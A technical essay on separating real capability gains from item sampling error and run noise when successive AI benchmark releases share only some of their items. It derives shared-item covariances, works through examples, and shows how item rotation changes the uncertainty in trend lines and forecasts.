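# Separating capability trends from item sampling noise in overlapping benchmark results

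## What a benchmark score contains besides capability

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of answers that pass. Developers and outside evaluators run the same benchmark on successive models and treat rising scores as a record of progress, but the set of tasks often changes between tests. In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, removed 15 tasks from its suite, added 73 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). If one model is tested before such an update and another after it, their task sets only partly overlap, which makes the difference between their scores hard to interpret.

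For example, a model scores 50% on a benchmark of 100 items, where an item is a single question or task. Its successor scores 56% on a later version that keeps 75 of those items, called the overlap, and replaces the other 25 with new ones. It is hard to tell from these two scores alone how much of the 6-point gain is progress.

Totals of 50% and 56% on two versions of a 100-item benchmark don't show how much better the second model is. Suppose the first model solved 40 of the 75 shared items and 10 of the 25 that the maintainers later retired. The second model could have reached 56% by solving 42 of the shared items and 14 of the new ones. Its accuracy on the shared items would then be only 2.7 points higher, and much of the gain would probably come from replacing a hard batch of items with an easier one. It could also have reached 56% by solving 46 of the shared items and 10 of the new ones.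 It would then be 8 points better on the shared items, and the new batch would make the improvement look smaller.

### Three parts of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out a way to handle this for language models. Miller supposes that the items in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger stock of possible items, which nobody has seen and which may be purely hypothetical. This stock is the item population. For each item *i* the model has an average mark *x*ᵢ, the mark it would average if it answered that item over and over. A single attempt earns

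*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *ε*ᵢ is a random part that averages zero. The mean of *x* over the whole population is *μ*, and *μ* is what "capability" will mean throughout: a model's expected score over the item population. Sometimes it is handier to work with a transformation of *μ*, such as the logit (the logarithm of the odds of success), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The score on one particular item set is never the capability, only an estimate of it.

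Averaging over the *n* items in the benchmark gives

score = *μ* + (*x̄* − *μ*) + *ε̄*

The middle term is item sampling error, which comes from having drawn these items rather than others from the same population. The last term is run noise, the variation between runs when the same model answers the same items again. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes this variation to random sampling of the model's output, nondeterministic hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure.

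The law of total variance fixes the size of the two errors. It holds that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within groups. Each item is a group here, and the attempts at it are the members, so

Var(score) = [Var(*x*) + E(*σ*²)] / *n*

where *σ*² is the variance of single attempts at one item. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and E(*σ*²) is 1/6. On 100 items, that gives an item sampling error with a standard deviation of 2.9 points and run noise with one of 4.1 points. Variances add where standard deviations do not, so the total is 5.0 points. Letting the model answer every item six times and averaging the marks brings the total down to 3.3. No number of further attempts can bring it below 2.9, because repetition does nothing about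 which items are in the set.

The same score can contain very different mixtures of run noise and item sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness and gets 50 right. A rerun would reproduce the 50 exactly, but a different 100 questions from the same source would typically move the score by about 5 points. The total is the same as in Miller's case, but here it is all item sampling error. When items are marked right or wrong on a single attempt, the score and the number of items determine the total variance, but repeated attempts are needed to separate run noise from item sampling error. The separation matters a good deal when benchmarks overlap, because run noise is new for every model while the shared items keep their difficulty.

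Miller advises against reducing run noise by lowering a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In the evenly spread true-or-false case, a temperature of zero makes the model certain to succeed on every item where it had a better than even chance and certain to fail on every other item. This eliminates run noise but triples Var(*x*), from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, but reruns can no longer reduce any of it.

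The formula assumes that the maintainers drew the items independently, but many benchmarks contain families of related items. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in data from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The formula also leaves out the effect of choices such as the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats these choices as fixed features of a design, whose effect does not shrink with more items or more attempts. If the maintainers change the scoring method between two releases, the resulting jump in scores is neither kind of noise.

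### These items, or items like them

Whether a score contains item sampling error depends on what it is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of items, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Benchmark accuracy has no item sampling error because the fixed set is the whole population, so run noise is the only error left.

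Sometimes the fixed set of items is itself what matters. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems. If a model proves a famous conjecture, the result matters even though it is a single item. A firm that wants to know whether a model can clear its current backlog of 300 software faults is also asking about a fixed set. If the firm wants to know about next year's faults, it is asking about a population. Most benchmark users are too, since they read a coding score as information about code the model has not yet seen.

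Whether two models differ significantly can depend on whether we compare benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of the work by Keller and colleagues, shows that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The opposite mistake is to report only the spread between reruns and let readers take it for the total uncertainty. Wang finds this mistake in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. It also occurs in training curves, which plot scores on the same items as training proceeds. Two curves can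 look smooth and well separated without showing the uncertainty from item sampling. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and machine reasoning, reports both sources of uncertainty. Its sample of 37 questions contributes a standard error of 0.15 on its marking scale, out of a total of 0.17.

The fixed-set question has only a partial answer for the two models at 50% and 56%. We can compare them directly on the 75 items they both faced, but their headline scores come from different sets of items. Anyone who subtracts one score from the other assumes that both sets represent a larger pool of items.

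### The objection that nobody drew the items

People write benchmark items or gather them from whatever material is at hand, then discard the ones that do not work, so the items are not a random sample of any population. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, observes that developers often build benchmarks from convenience samples of existing data without specifying the domain in a principled way. In a January note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years, and it calls the distribution behind its tasks "not super well-defined". On this view, a standard error for sampling from the population gives a precise figure for a population that does not exist.

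Miller concedes most of that by describing the population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The population is a modelling device for estimating how far the score would have moved if the same people, working in the same way, had ended up with a different set of items. Scores on hand-picked sets can move in this way as much as any others. A check from March 2026 gives an idea of the scale. METR (2026) recalculated its results without the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public. Most models' results changed little, but the estimated length of task that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of optimisation tasks at which it excelled. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspected that the drop simply illustrated how much a few tasks can matter.

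How useful it is to treat benchmark items as a sample from a larger population depends on how the makers choose them. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, says conclusions should carry over to a new evaluation if its questions have the same difficulty distribution as the old one. This is reasonable when the maintainers write replacement items to the same brief. It fails when they start looking for a different kind of item, and adding more items then doesn't help because the average score settles around the wrong value.

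Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, call this failure measure mismatch. Suppose two models do equally well on easy items but very differently on hard ones. They will score nearly the same on a benchmark made mostly of easy items and further apart on one with more hard items, and neither result is due to sampling luck. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and compared each with an even spread over the difficulty range. In 10 of them, the items would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the range to match it. The even spread is only a default for evaluators who have no view about the right mix, so the finding doesn't show that those 10 benchmarks are wrong. It does mean that "items like these" is too vague a description of a population, and that an analyst who relies on such a population should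 specify its mix of difficulties.

Capability in the sense of *μ* is narrower than what people mean by "reasoning" or "coding ability", even when the item population is well specified. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site that the top-scoring models had in their training data. More items from the same site would confirm the high scores without showing whether the models can code. The statistics of overlapping benchmarks can recover only *μ*.

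### Identical, new and partly shared items

Once the population of items is defined, comparisons between two releases fall into three cases. In the simplest, both models answer the same items, so the same sampling luck affects both scores. If the set happens to be easy, both scores are too high, but the gap between them has much less error than either score. The error cancels completely only if the item set shifts both scores equally. Items that are easy for one model may be hard for another, so some of the error remains.

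In the second case, all the items are new. Wang likens this to comparing one candidate's 50% on this year's exam with another's 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, and there is no way to tell from the two marks alone. The two item sampling errors are independent, so their variances add. For two models near 50% on separate sets of 100 items, each answered once, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so two equally capable models could easily differ by 6 points.

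The tests behind the 50% and 56% scores share three quarters of their items, and the remaining quarter was drawn separately for each. Treating the two sets as identical usually understates the error in the gap between the scores, while treating them as entirely separate usually overstates it. For example, the confidence intervals in METR's January update represent the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks, although METR points out that the old and new suites overlap substantially. Over a longer series, the amount of overlap also varies. Neighbouring releases may share most of their items and distant ones none, so an easy batch raises the scores of several successive models before it is dropped.

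### Why forecasts depend on the distinction

Forecasters mostly want a rate of change. In its January note on limitations, METR treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than the exact figure for any one model. If the set of items is fixed, an unusually easy sample raises early and late scores together, so the trend line keeps much of its slope. If items are added or removed over time, the sampling error at the start of the series differs from the error at the end, and that difference changes the measured slope.

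Extrapolation multiplies any error in the estimated gain per release. An analyst who extends a gain of 6 points per release over four more releases forecasts a score of 80%. The forecast is 67% with the 2.7 points from the first version of the example and 88% with the 8 points from the second.

Doubling times are even more sensitive, because the error compounds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For models since 2023, the old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the updated suite gave 131. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 21-fold at the first rate and 48-fold at the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the two fits also use somewhat different sets of models, so sampling luck may not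 explain the whole gap.

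## How shared items make two scores err together

The shared-item covariance measures how strongly the errors of two scores move together because the releases have items in common.

### Deriving the covariance

Release *s* scores one model on *n*ₛ items, release *t* scores its successor on *n*ₜ items, and *m* items appear in both sets. Each score is an average of marks. The covariance between the scores is therefore the average covariance over all *n*ₛ × *n*ₜ ways of pairing an item from the first set with an item from the second. If the maintainers drew the items independently, the marks on two different items are unrelated and such a pairing contributes nothing. Only the *m* pairings of a shared item with itself remain. Each contributes *g*, the covariance of the two models' results across the item population, so

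Cov(scoreₛ, scoreₜ) = *m* *g* / (*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

The value of *g* is positive when items that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. The formula assumes that the maintainers chose which items to keep without regard to how these models did on them.

Let *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ be the variances of the two models' marks across items, and let *r* = *g* / √(*v*ₛ *v*ₜ) be the item-level correlation. Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors gives the correlation between the errors of the scores:

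error correlation = *r* *m* / √(*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

For sets of equal size, this is *r* times the share of items that the maintainers kept. A benchmark that grows from 100 to 400 items and keeps all the old ones has an error correlation of *r*/2. The variance of the measured gain follows:

Var(scoreₜ − scoreₛ) = *v*ₛ/*n*ₛ + *v*ₜ/*n*ₜ − 2*m* *g* / (*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

The last term disappears when the two sets share no items. If the sets are identical, the formula becomes the variance for a paired comparison, in which the analyst subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item and studies the differences.

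Run noise adds nothing to *g*, because one model's run noise is independent of the other model's marks. Miller and Wang both show that this leaves only the covariance between the two sets of average marks. But run noise does increase *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ, so it lowers *r*. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, and every item is equally hard for both models. Then *g* is 1/12. With one attempt per item, the variance of the marks is 1/4, so *r* is only 1/3 despite the identical difficulties. With six attempts per item, the variance falls to 1/9 and *r* rises to 3/4, while *g* stays at 1/12. An analyst who takes *r* from one study and standard errors from another therefore needs to check that both used the same number of attempts per item.

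### Two releases of 200 items

Suppose that two releases have 200 items each and share 150. The old model scores 50%, the new one scores 60%, each model answers every item once, and *r* is 0.5. On the shared items, results like these would be typical:

| Shared items | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Old model wrong | 27 | 48 | 75 |
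| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The item variances are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so *g* is 0.5 × √(0.25 × 0.24), or about 0.122. If the analyst ignores the overlap, the variance of the gain is 0.25/200 + 0.24/200 = 0.00245, and its standard error is 4.9 points. The shared-item covariance is 150 × 0.122 / 40,000, or about 0.00046. Subtracting it twice leaves a variance of 0.00153 and a standard error of 3.9 points. If the releases shared all 200 items, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

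Splitting the gain into its parts gives the same answer. The 150 shared items contribute a variance of 150 × (0.25 + 0.24 − 0.245) / 40,000 = 0.00092. The 50 retired and 50 new items contribute 50 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 40,000 = 0.00061. The sum is 0.00153. The retired and new items are a quarter of each set, but they produce 40% of the variance.

The 95% interval for the 10-point gain runs from about 0.3 to 19.7 points without the covariance and from 2.3 to 17.7 with it. In the earlier example, where models scored 50% and 56% on 100-item sets that shared 75 items, the same *r* gives a standard error of 5.6 points instead of 7, so the 6-point gain could still easily be luck.

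Comparing the 200-item models on only their 150 shared items gives a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly larger than the 3.9 for the difference between their full scores. If *r* were above 0.57, the shared items alone would give the more precise estimate, because the retired and new items would add more noise than information to the full-score difference. Weighting the difference on the shared items and the difference on the retired and new items by their precision gives a smaller standard error than either approach, 3.7 points at *r* = 0.5.

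Overlap also affects how many items an evaluator needs. Miller considers two models without run noise, whose success rates across items are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9 per item and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 items. The 1/9 appears to be a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 items. If the models were tested on separate sets that shared only half their items, each set would need about 1,090 items, and with no shared items each would need about 1,450.

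### How strongly results correlate on real evaluations

Wang's study has the broadest measurements of how model results vary together. It compares every pair of models on the same items, more than 100,000 pairs, and its noise plots include only pairs with reasonably close scores. On most evaluations, the paired difference has about the same variance as one model's marks. For two models of similar accuracy, this means *v* + *v* − 2*g* ≈ *v*, so the covariance *g* is about half of *v* and the correlation *r* is about 0.5.

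Wang explains this value by assuming that a model's success rates across items follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the model's accuracy. The model then solves most items either nearly always or nearly never. If both models have the same success rate on each item, exactly half the variance of a single mark comes from differences between items, and that half is *g*. This assumption fits most of the data well, except for scores near the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the two models' marks are closer to independent.

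Anthropic reported correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the frontier models of 2024 on popular evaluations. In the 200-item example, the standard error would be 4.4 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 3.4 points at 0.7. Neither source measured partly overlapping sets, so applying their values to a benchmark with item turnover is an assumption.

For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives rounded figures for two models near 50%:

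| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the error by about the same amount, and using both reduces it far more because they remove different parts of it. The rounded figures for averaged attempts imply a correlation of very roughly 0.75 to 0.95 between the models' average marks, compared with 0.5 for single attempts.

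Wang finds that paired run noise usually exceeds paired item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the item part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the run part. The public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, have only one answer per task, so they show only the combined noise. Wang therefore also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and found that the item part was about a sixth of the run part. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But which kind of noise is larger depends on the sampling temperature. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2.

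With all items shared, then, extra attempts can be very effective. They help less when some items change, because the retired and new items bring back item sampling error that pairing would have removed. The standard errors below, in points, apply Wang's difficulty model to the 200-item example and assume that each item is about equally hard, relative to the others, for both models:

| Items shared | One attempt per item | Unlimited attempts |
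|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 150 of 200 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| All 200 | 3.5 | close to 0 |

Extra attempts also raise the correlation between the two scores' errors, in this case from 0.375 to 0.75. Running each evaluation many times makes a developer's scores more precise, but most of the remaining error carries over to the next release.

### Why successive models fail on the same items

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, they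 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

This agreement rate measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on items they both got wrong, whereas *r* depends on whether they fail on the same items in the first place. The agreement rate still makes independent errors implausible, and it suggests which pairs of models are likely to have a high *r*. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, for models with the same base architecture and for pairs in which both models were accurate. Successive releases from one developer often meet all three conditions. A value of *r* estimated from unrelated models may therefore be too low for successive releases, and *r* may change over a long series of them.

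In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since any such error affects both models' gaps.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Every model used as a judge in this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If an old model is weaker than the judge and its successor is stronger, the judge understates the gain. The covariance formula cannot correct for this, because the error has the same direction whichever items the maintainers draw.

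### Estimating *g*, with and without item results

If both models' marks on the shared items are available, *g* is the sample covariance of those marks. For right-or-wrong marks, it is approximately the share of shared items that both models solved, minus the product of their accuracies on those items. In the table of 150 items, that is 63/150 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, close to the assumed 0.122. If the models answered each item several times, the analyst averages each model's marks on each item before taking the covariance.

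A single attempt per item is enough to estimate *g* without bias, because the two models' run noise is independent. Item sampling variance for a single model is harder to estimate, because the variance of its item averages includes run noise that adding items does not remove. Wang tested this by drawing five answers per item from the MATH500 data. Without a correction for the small number of attempts, the estimate of paired item variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled items. The correction subtracts the average within-item variance divided by one less than the number of attempts.

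With 150 shared items and a true *r* of 0.5, the estimate of *r* has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Shifting *r* by two standard errors in either direction would put the standard error of the gain at about 3.6 or 4.2 points, so even an imprecise estimate is better than ignoring the overlap.

Many developers publish only average scores. Miller's formula for a paired comparison can then be adapted to partial overlap:

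SE(gain)² = SEₛ² + SEₜ² − 2 SEₛ SEₜ × *r* *m* / √(*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

The analyst has to know how many items the sets share and assume a value for *r*. Setting *r* to zero gives the largest standard error, as long as the true correlation is not negative. The accuracies also limit how high *r* can be. Models at 50% and 60% can both be right on at most half the items, so *g* is at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and *r* is at most 0.82. In the 200-item example, the standard error must then lie between 3.1 and 4.9 points. A sensible report would give the result for *r* = 0.5, along with those for 0.3 and 0.7, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

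### Related items create covariance too

The derivation dropped every pairing of two different items because it assumed that the maintainers drew items independently. If two items come from one family, such as variants of a template or faults in the same software project, a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the other. Two releases can then have correlated errors without sharing a single item. The covariance becomes

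(*m* *g* + *k* *h*) / (*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

where *k* is the number of pairings of two different items from the same family, one from each set, and *h* is the covariance between one model's result on an item and the other model's result on a related item. Each family contributes many such pairings, so *k* can be far larger than *m*.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect of families on single scores. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. For a small mathematics model, results on two variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. In SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories, only about 3% of the variance in a typical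 system's results lay between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation of scores from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Suppose that two releases each use ten variants of the same ten templates, with no problem in common, and that the within-family correlation is 0.74. If template difficulty carried over fully from one model to the next, the error correlation would be 10 × 0.74 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or 0.97. If it carried over half as strongly, the correlation would be 0.48. With a within-family correlation of 0.034, as in SWE-bench Verified, and ten tasks from each of ten repositories, the error correlation would be up to 0.26. These values are illustrative because Qiu did not measure how far family effects carry over between models.

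The choice of families counts as sampling error only when the question is about more than those families, for example about software in general rather than those 12 repositories.

Miller's clustered formula for paired comparisons can be extended to partial overlap. For each family, the analyst sums the second model's deviations from its average score and divides by *n*ₜ, then does the same for the first model with *n*ₛ and subtracts. The squares of these differences, summed over all families, estimate the variance of the gain. This method accounts for both shared and related items, but it needs many families. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to obtain 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with tasks from two repositories, and never with tasks from one. Widening the ordinary intervals with a within-family correlation from ten other systems brought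 coverage to about 94%.

### Small item sets need different intervals

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. This width relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent marks are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items and known true accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the items, were also too narrow.

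The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If a model solves 20 items out of 20, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives nearly the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score on independent items. For items grouped in families, the only method they tested that worked across sample sizes was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each family.

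Pairing makes the shortage of data worse in one respect, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. In the 200-item example, the models disagree on 39 of the 150 shared items. With 30 shared items, they would disagree on about eight, too few for a normal approximation to be safe. In simulations with identical item sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that when there were few items, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had coverage well below their stated level. Their alternative method jointly estimates both models' accuracies and the correlation between the models' results.

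Their simulations covered identical and separate item sets, but the paired model can be extended to partial overlap. Shared items provide data on both accuracies and the correlation, while retired and new items each provide data on one accuracy. For sets of several hundred items with scores away from 0% and 100%, fitting this model matters less than getting the covariance right. The shortfall at 100 items corresponds to intervals about 10% too narrow, whereas ignoring the overlap in the 200-item example makes them about 26% too wide.

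## How item rotation changes the error in a trend line

If the same items tend to be easy for both models, overlap makes the gain between two releases more certain. The slope of a trend line through a whole series depends on every pair of releases, so overlap can make the slope more or less certain, depending on which releases share items.

### The slope of a line through five releases

Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to get the slope. A release at time *t* has the weight

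*c*ₜ = (*t* − *t̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* is the average time. For five equally spaced releases, the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the slope mainly compares the last two scores with the first two. For any pattern of overlap, its variance is

Var(slope) = Σₛ Σₜ *c*ₛ *c*ₜ Cov(scoreₛ, scoreₜ)

where the covariances come from the shared-item formula. If all five errors have the variance *σ*² and the errors of releases *k* steps apart have the correlation *ρ*ₖ, this becomes

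Var(slope) = 0.1*σ*² × (1 + 0.8*ρ*₁ − 0.2*ρ*₂ − 0.8*ρ*₃ − 0.8*ρ*₄)

Correlation between the errors of neighbouring releases increases the variance of the slope, because neighbours mostly lie in the same half of the series and a shared error tilts the line. Correlation between releases three or four steps apart reduces the variance, because these releases lie at opposite ends of the series and the shared error cancels when the slope is calculated.

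Suppose all five releases use identical items and the item-level correlation *r* is 0.5 for every pair. All four error correlations are then 0.5, and the slope's standard error is 0.71 times what it would be with independent errors. An easy item set may still put the whole line too high.

If the maintainers replace a third of the items each time, neighbouring releases share two thirds of their items, releases two steps apart share one third, and more distant releases share none. With *r* = 0.5, the error correlations for releases one, two, three and four steps apart are 1/3, 1/6, 0 and 0, and the standard error is 1.11 times what it would be if the errors were independent. With *r* = 1, it is 1.21 times that value, but this would require that the models have no run noise and that each item is equally hard for every model.

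For 200-item sets and scores near 50%, the standard error of the slope is 1.12 points per release with independent errors, 0.79 with identical items and 1.24 with a third replaced each time, taking *r* as 0.5. The table gives the relative standard errors for other schemes:

| Items in each new release | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All the same | 0.71 | 0 |
| A sixth replaced | 0.97 | 0.93 |
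| A quarter replaced | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| A third replaced | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Half replaced, oldest first | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Half permanent, half new | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Two releases in, two out, two in | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In each of the last three schemes, neighbouring releases share half their items. Compared with independent errors, the slope is less certain if the oldest half leaves each time and more certain if the same half always stays. The amount of overlap between neighbours therefore isn't enough to work out the error in a trend.

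The final row is the design of an earlier version of Israel's labour force survey, which Pfeffermann describes in *Time series modeling of repeated survey data*. Each group of respondents took part for two quarters, left for two and returned for two more, so half the sample was the same in successive quarters and half was the same as a year earlier. A benchmark could bring retired items back in the same way, but only if the maintainers had kept them secret in the meantime.

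### When identical items help less

The figure of 0.71 is based on *r* being the same for every pair, including the first and last models. This becomes unlikely as models improve. If the first model solves 20% of the items and the last solves 80%, *r* between them can be at most 0.25 for right-or-wrong marks. If *r* falls steadily from 0.5 between neighbours to 0.2 between the first and last releases, using identical items reduces the slope's standard error only to 0.96 times the independent value. An analyst with item results should therefore estimate *r* separately for each pair.

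The effect of rotation also depends on the length of the series. If a sixth of the items are replaced each time, the first and last of five releases still share a third of their items, so some of the sampling error at the two ends cancels. The first and last of twelve releases share no items. With *r* = 0.5, the relative standard error rises from 0.97 for five releases to 1.45 for twelve and 1.67 for 24. For a very long series in which each item stays for *w* releases, it approaches √(1 + (*w* − 1)*r*), which is 1.87 when *w* = 6. A longer series still gives a more precise slope, but each extra release improves it less than one would expect from the number of scores.

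### Errors that look like short trends

In a hypothetical benchmark with three batches of 100 items, the maintainers replace one batch at each release. Capability stays at 50%, and run noise is negligible. Two successive new batches happen to be 3 points easier than average, and all the others are average. The scores would be 50, 51, 52, 52, 51 and 50. The first three alone would show a steady gain of one point per release, although capability had not changed. Batches this easy would not be unusual, because Wang's difficulty model gives an item sampling error with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for a batch of 100 items and models near 50%.

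The error in each of these scores is the average luck of three batches:

*e*ₜ = (*u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₂) / 3

where *u*ₜ is the luck of the batch that entered at release *t*. This is a moving average of order 2, because it combines the newest piece of luck with the two before it. Pfeffermann's review credits Scott, Smith and Jones (1977) with the general result for surveys. If respondents stay for at most *q* + 1 rounds, the survey errors follow a moving average of order *q*:

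*e*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *θ*₁*u*ₜ₋₁ + … + *θ*_q *u*ₜ₋q

The *u* terms are uncorrelated, and the *θ* coefficients describe how strongly chance errors from earlier rounds carry over into later ones. Errors cannot carry over for more than *q* rounds because samples that far apart share no respondents.

The same result applies to a benchmark if its items stay for at most *q* + 1 releases, the batches are independent of one another, and the error variances and correlations stay the same over time. Pfeffermann points out that surveys can overlap through their clusters even when each round has new respondents. A benchmark has the same problem if its new items are written from old templates, and the limit of *q* + 1 releases then applies to the templates.

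Pfeffermann, Feder and Signorelli (1998), in *Estimation of Autocorrelations of Survey Errors with Application to Trend Estimation*, warn that correlated survey errors create spurious trends, which analysts must separate from trends in the population. Their method estimates the correlations between survey errors in a rotating sample, then combines them with a model of how the population values change. They illustrate it with small-area trends from the Australian labour force survey. Small areas have small samples, so their sampling error is larger and easier to mistake for a trend.

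Benchmark maintainers could look for the same persistence by scoring each batch separately. If three successive models each score 4 points higher on one batch than on the full set, the gap probably comes from the items, because general progress would raise both scores.

The standard errors from ordinary regression software tend to be too small to reveal these spurious trends. The software estimates the size of errors from the scatter of scores around the fitted line, but errors that persist for several releases move the line itself and leave less scatter. Suppose capability rises in a straight line over five releases, with a third of the items replaced each time. With *r* = 0.5, the software would typically report a standard error of about 0.82 on the scale used above, when the true value is 1.11. With *r* = 1, it would report 0.60 instead of 1.21. With identical items and the same *r* for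 every pair, the reported standard error is about right, because an error common to all releases changes neither the slope nor the scatter.

### Generalised least squares

An analyst who knows the error covariances can use generalised least squares to fit the line. The method puts the error variance of every release and the covariance of every pair in a matrix *V*. It then calculates

(intercept, slope) = (*X*′*V*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹ *X*′*V*⁻¹*y*

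where *y* holds the scores and *X* has a column of ones and a column of release times. The matrix (*X*′*V*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹ gives the variances of the two estimates. Ordinary least squares is the special case in which all errors have the same variance and no correlation. If the covariances are correct and capability follows a straight line, no other unbiased weighting of the scores gives a more precise slope.

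Survey researchers have long used estimates of this kind. Pfeffermann cites Patterson, who in 1950 derived the most precise unbiased linear estimates for partly overlapping samples in which the correlation between a person's answers fades exponentially over time. Patterson's method estimates the population value in each round and the change between successive rounds. A trend line adds the assumption that all the values lie on a straight line.

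With a third of the items replaced each time and *r* = 0.5, generalised least squares changes the weights from −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to about −0.22, −0.06, 0, 0.06 and 0.22. The relative standard error falls only from 1.11 to 1.10, so the main benefit of knowing the covariances is a confidence interval of the right width.

The gain is larger when *r* is 1. The weights are then −1/3, 1/6, 0, −1/6 and 1/3, and the standard error falls from 1.21 to 1.05. The second-to-last score has a negative weight because it shares two thirds of its items with the last score. If both scores are unusually high, the shared items are probably easy, and the negative weight cancels part of the error those items add to the slope.

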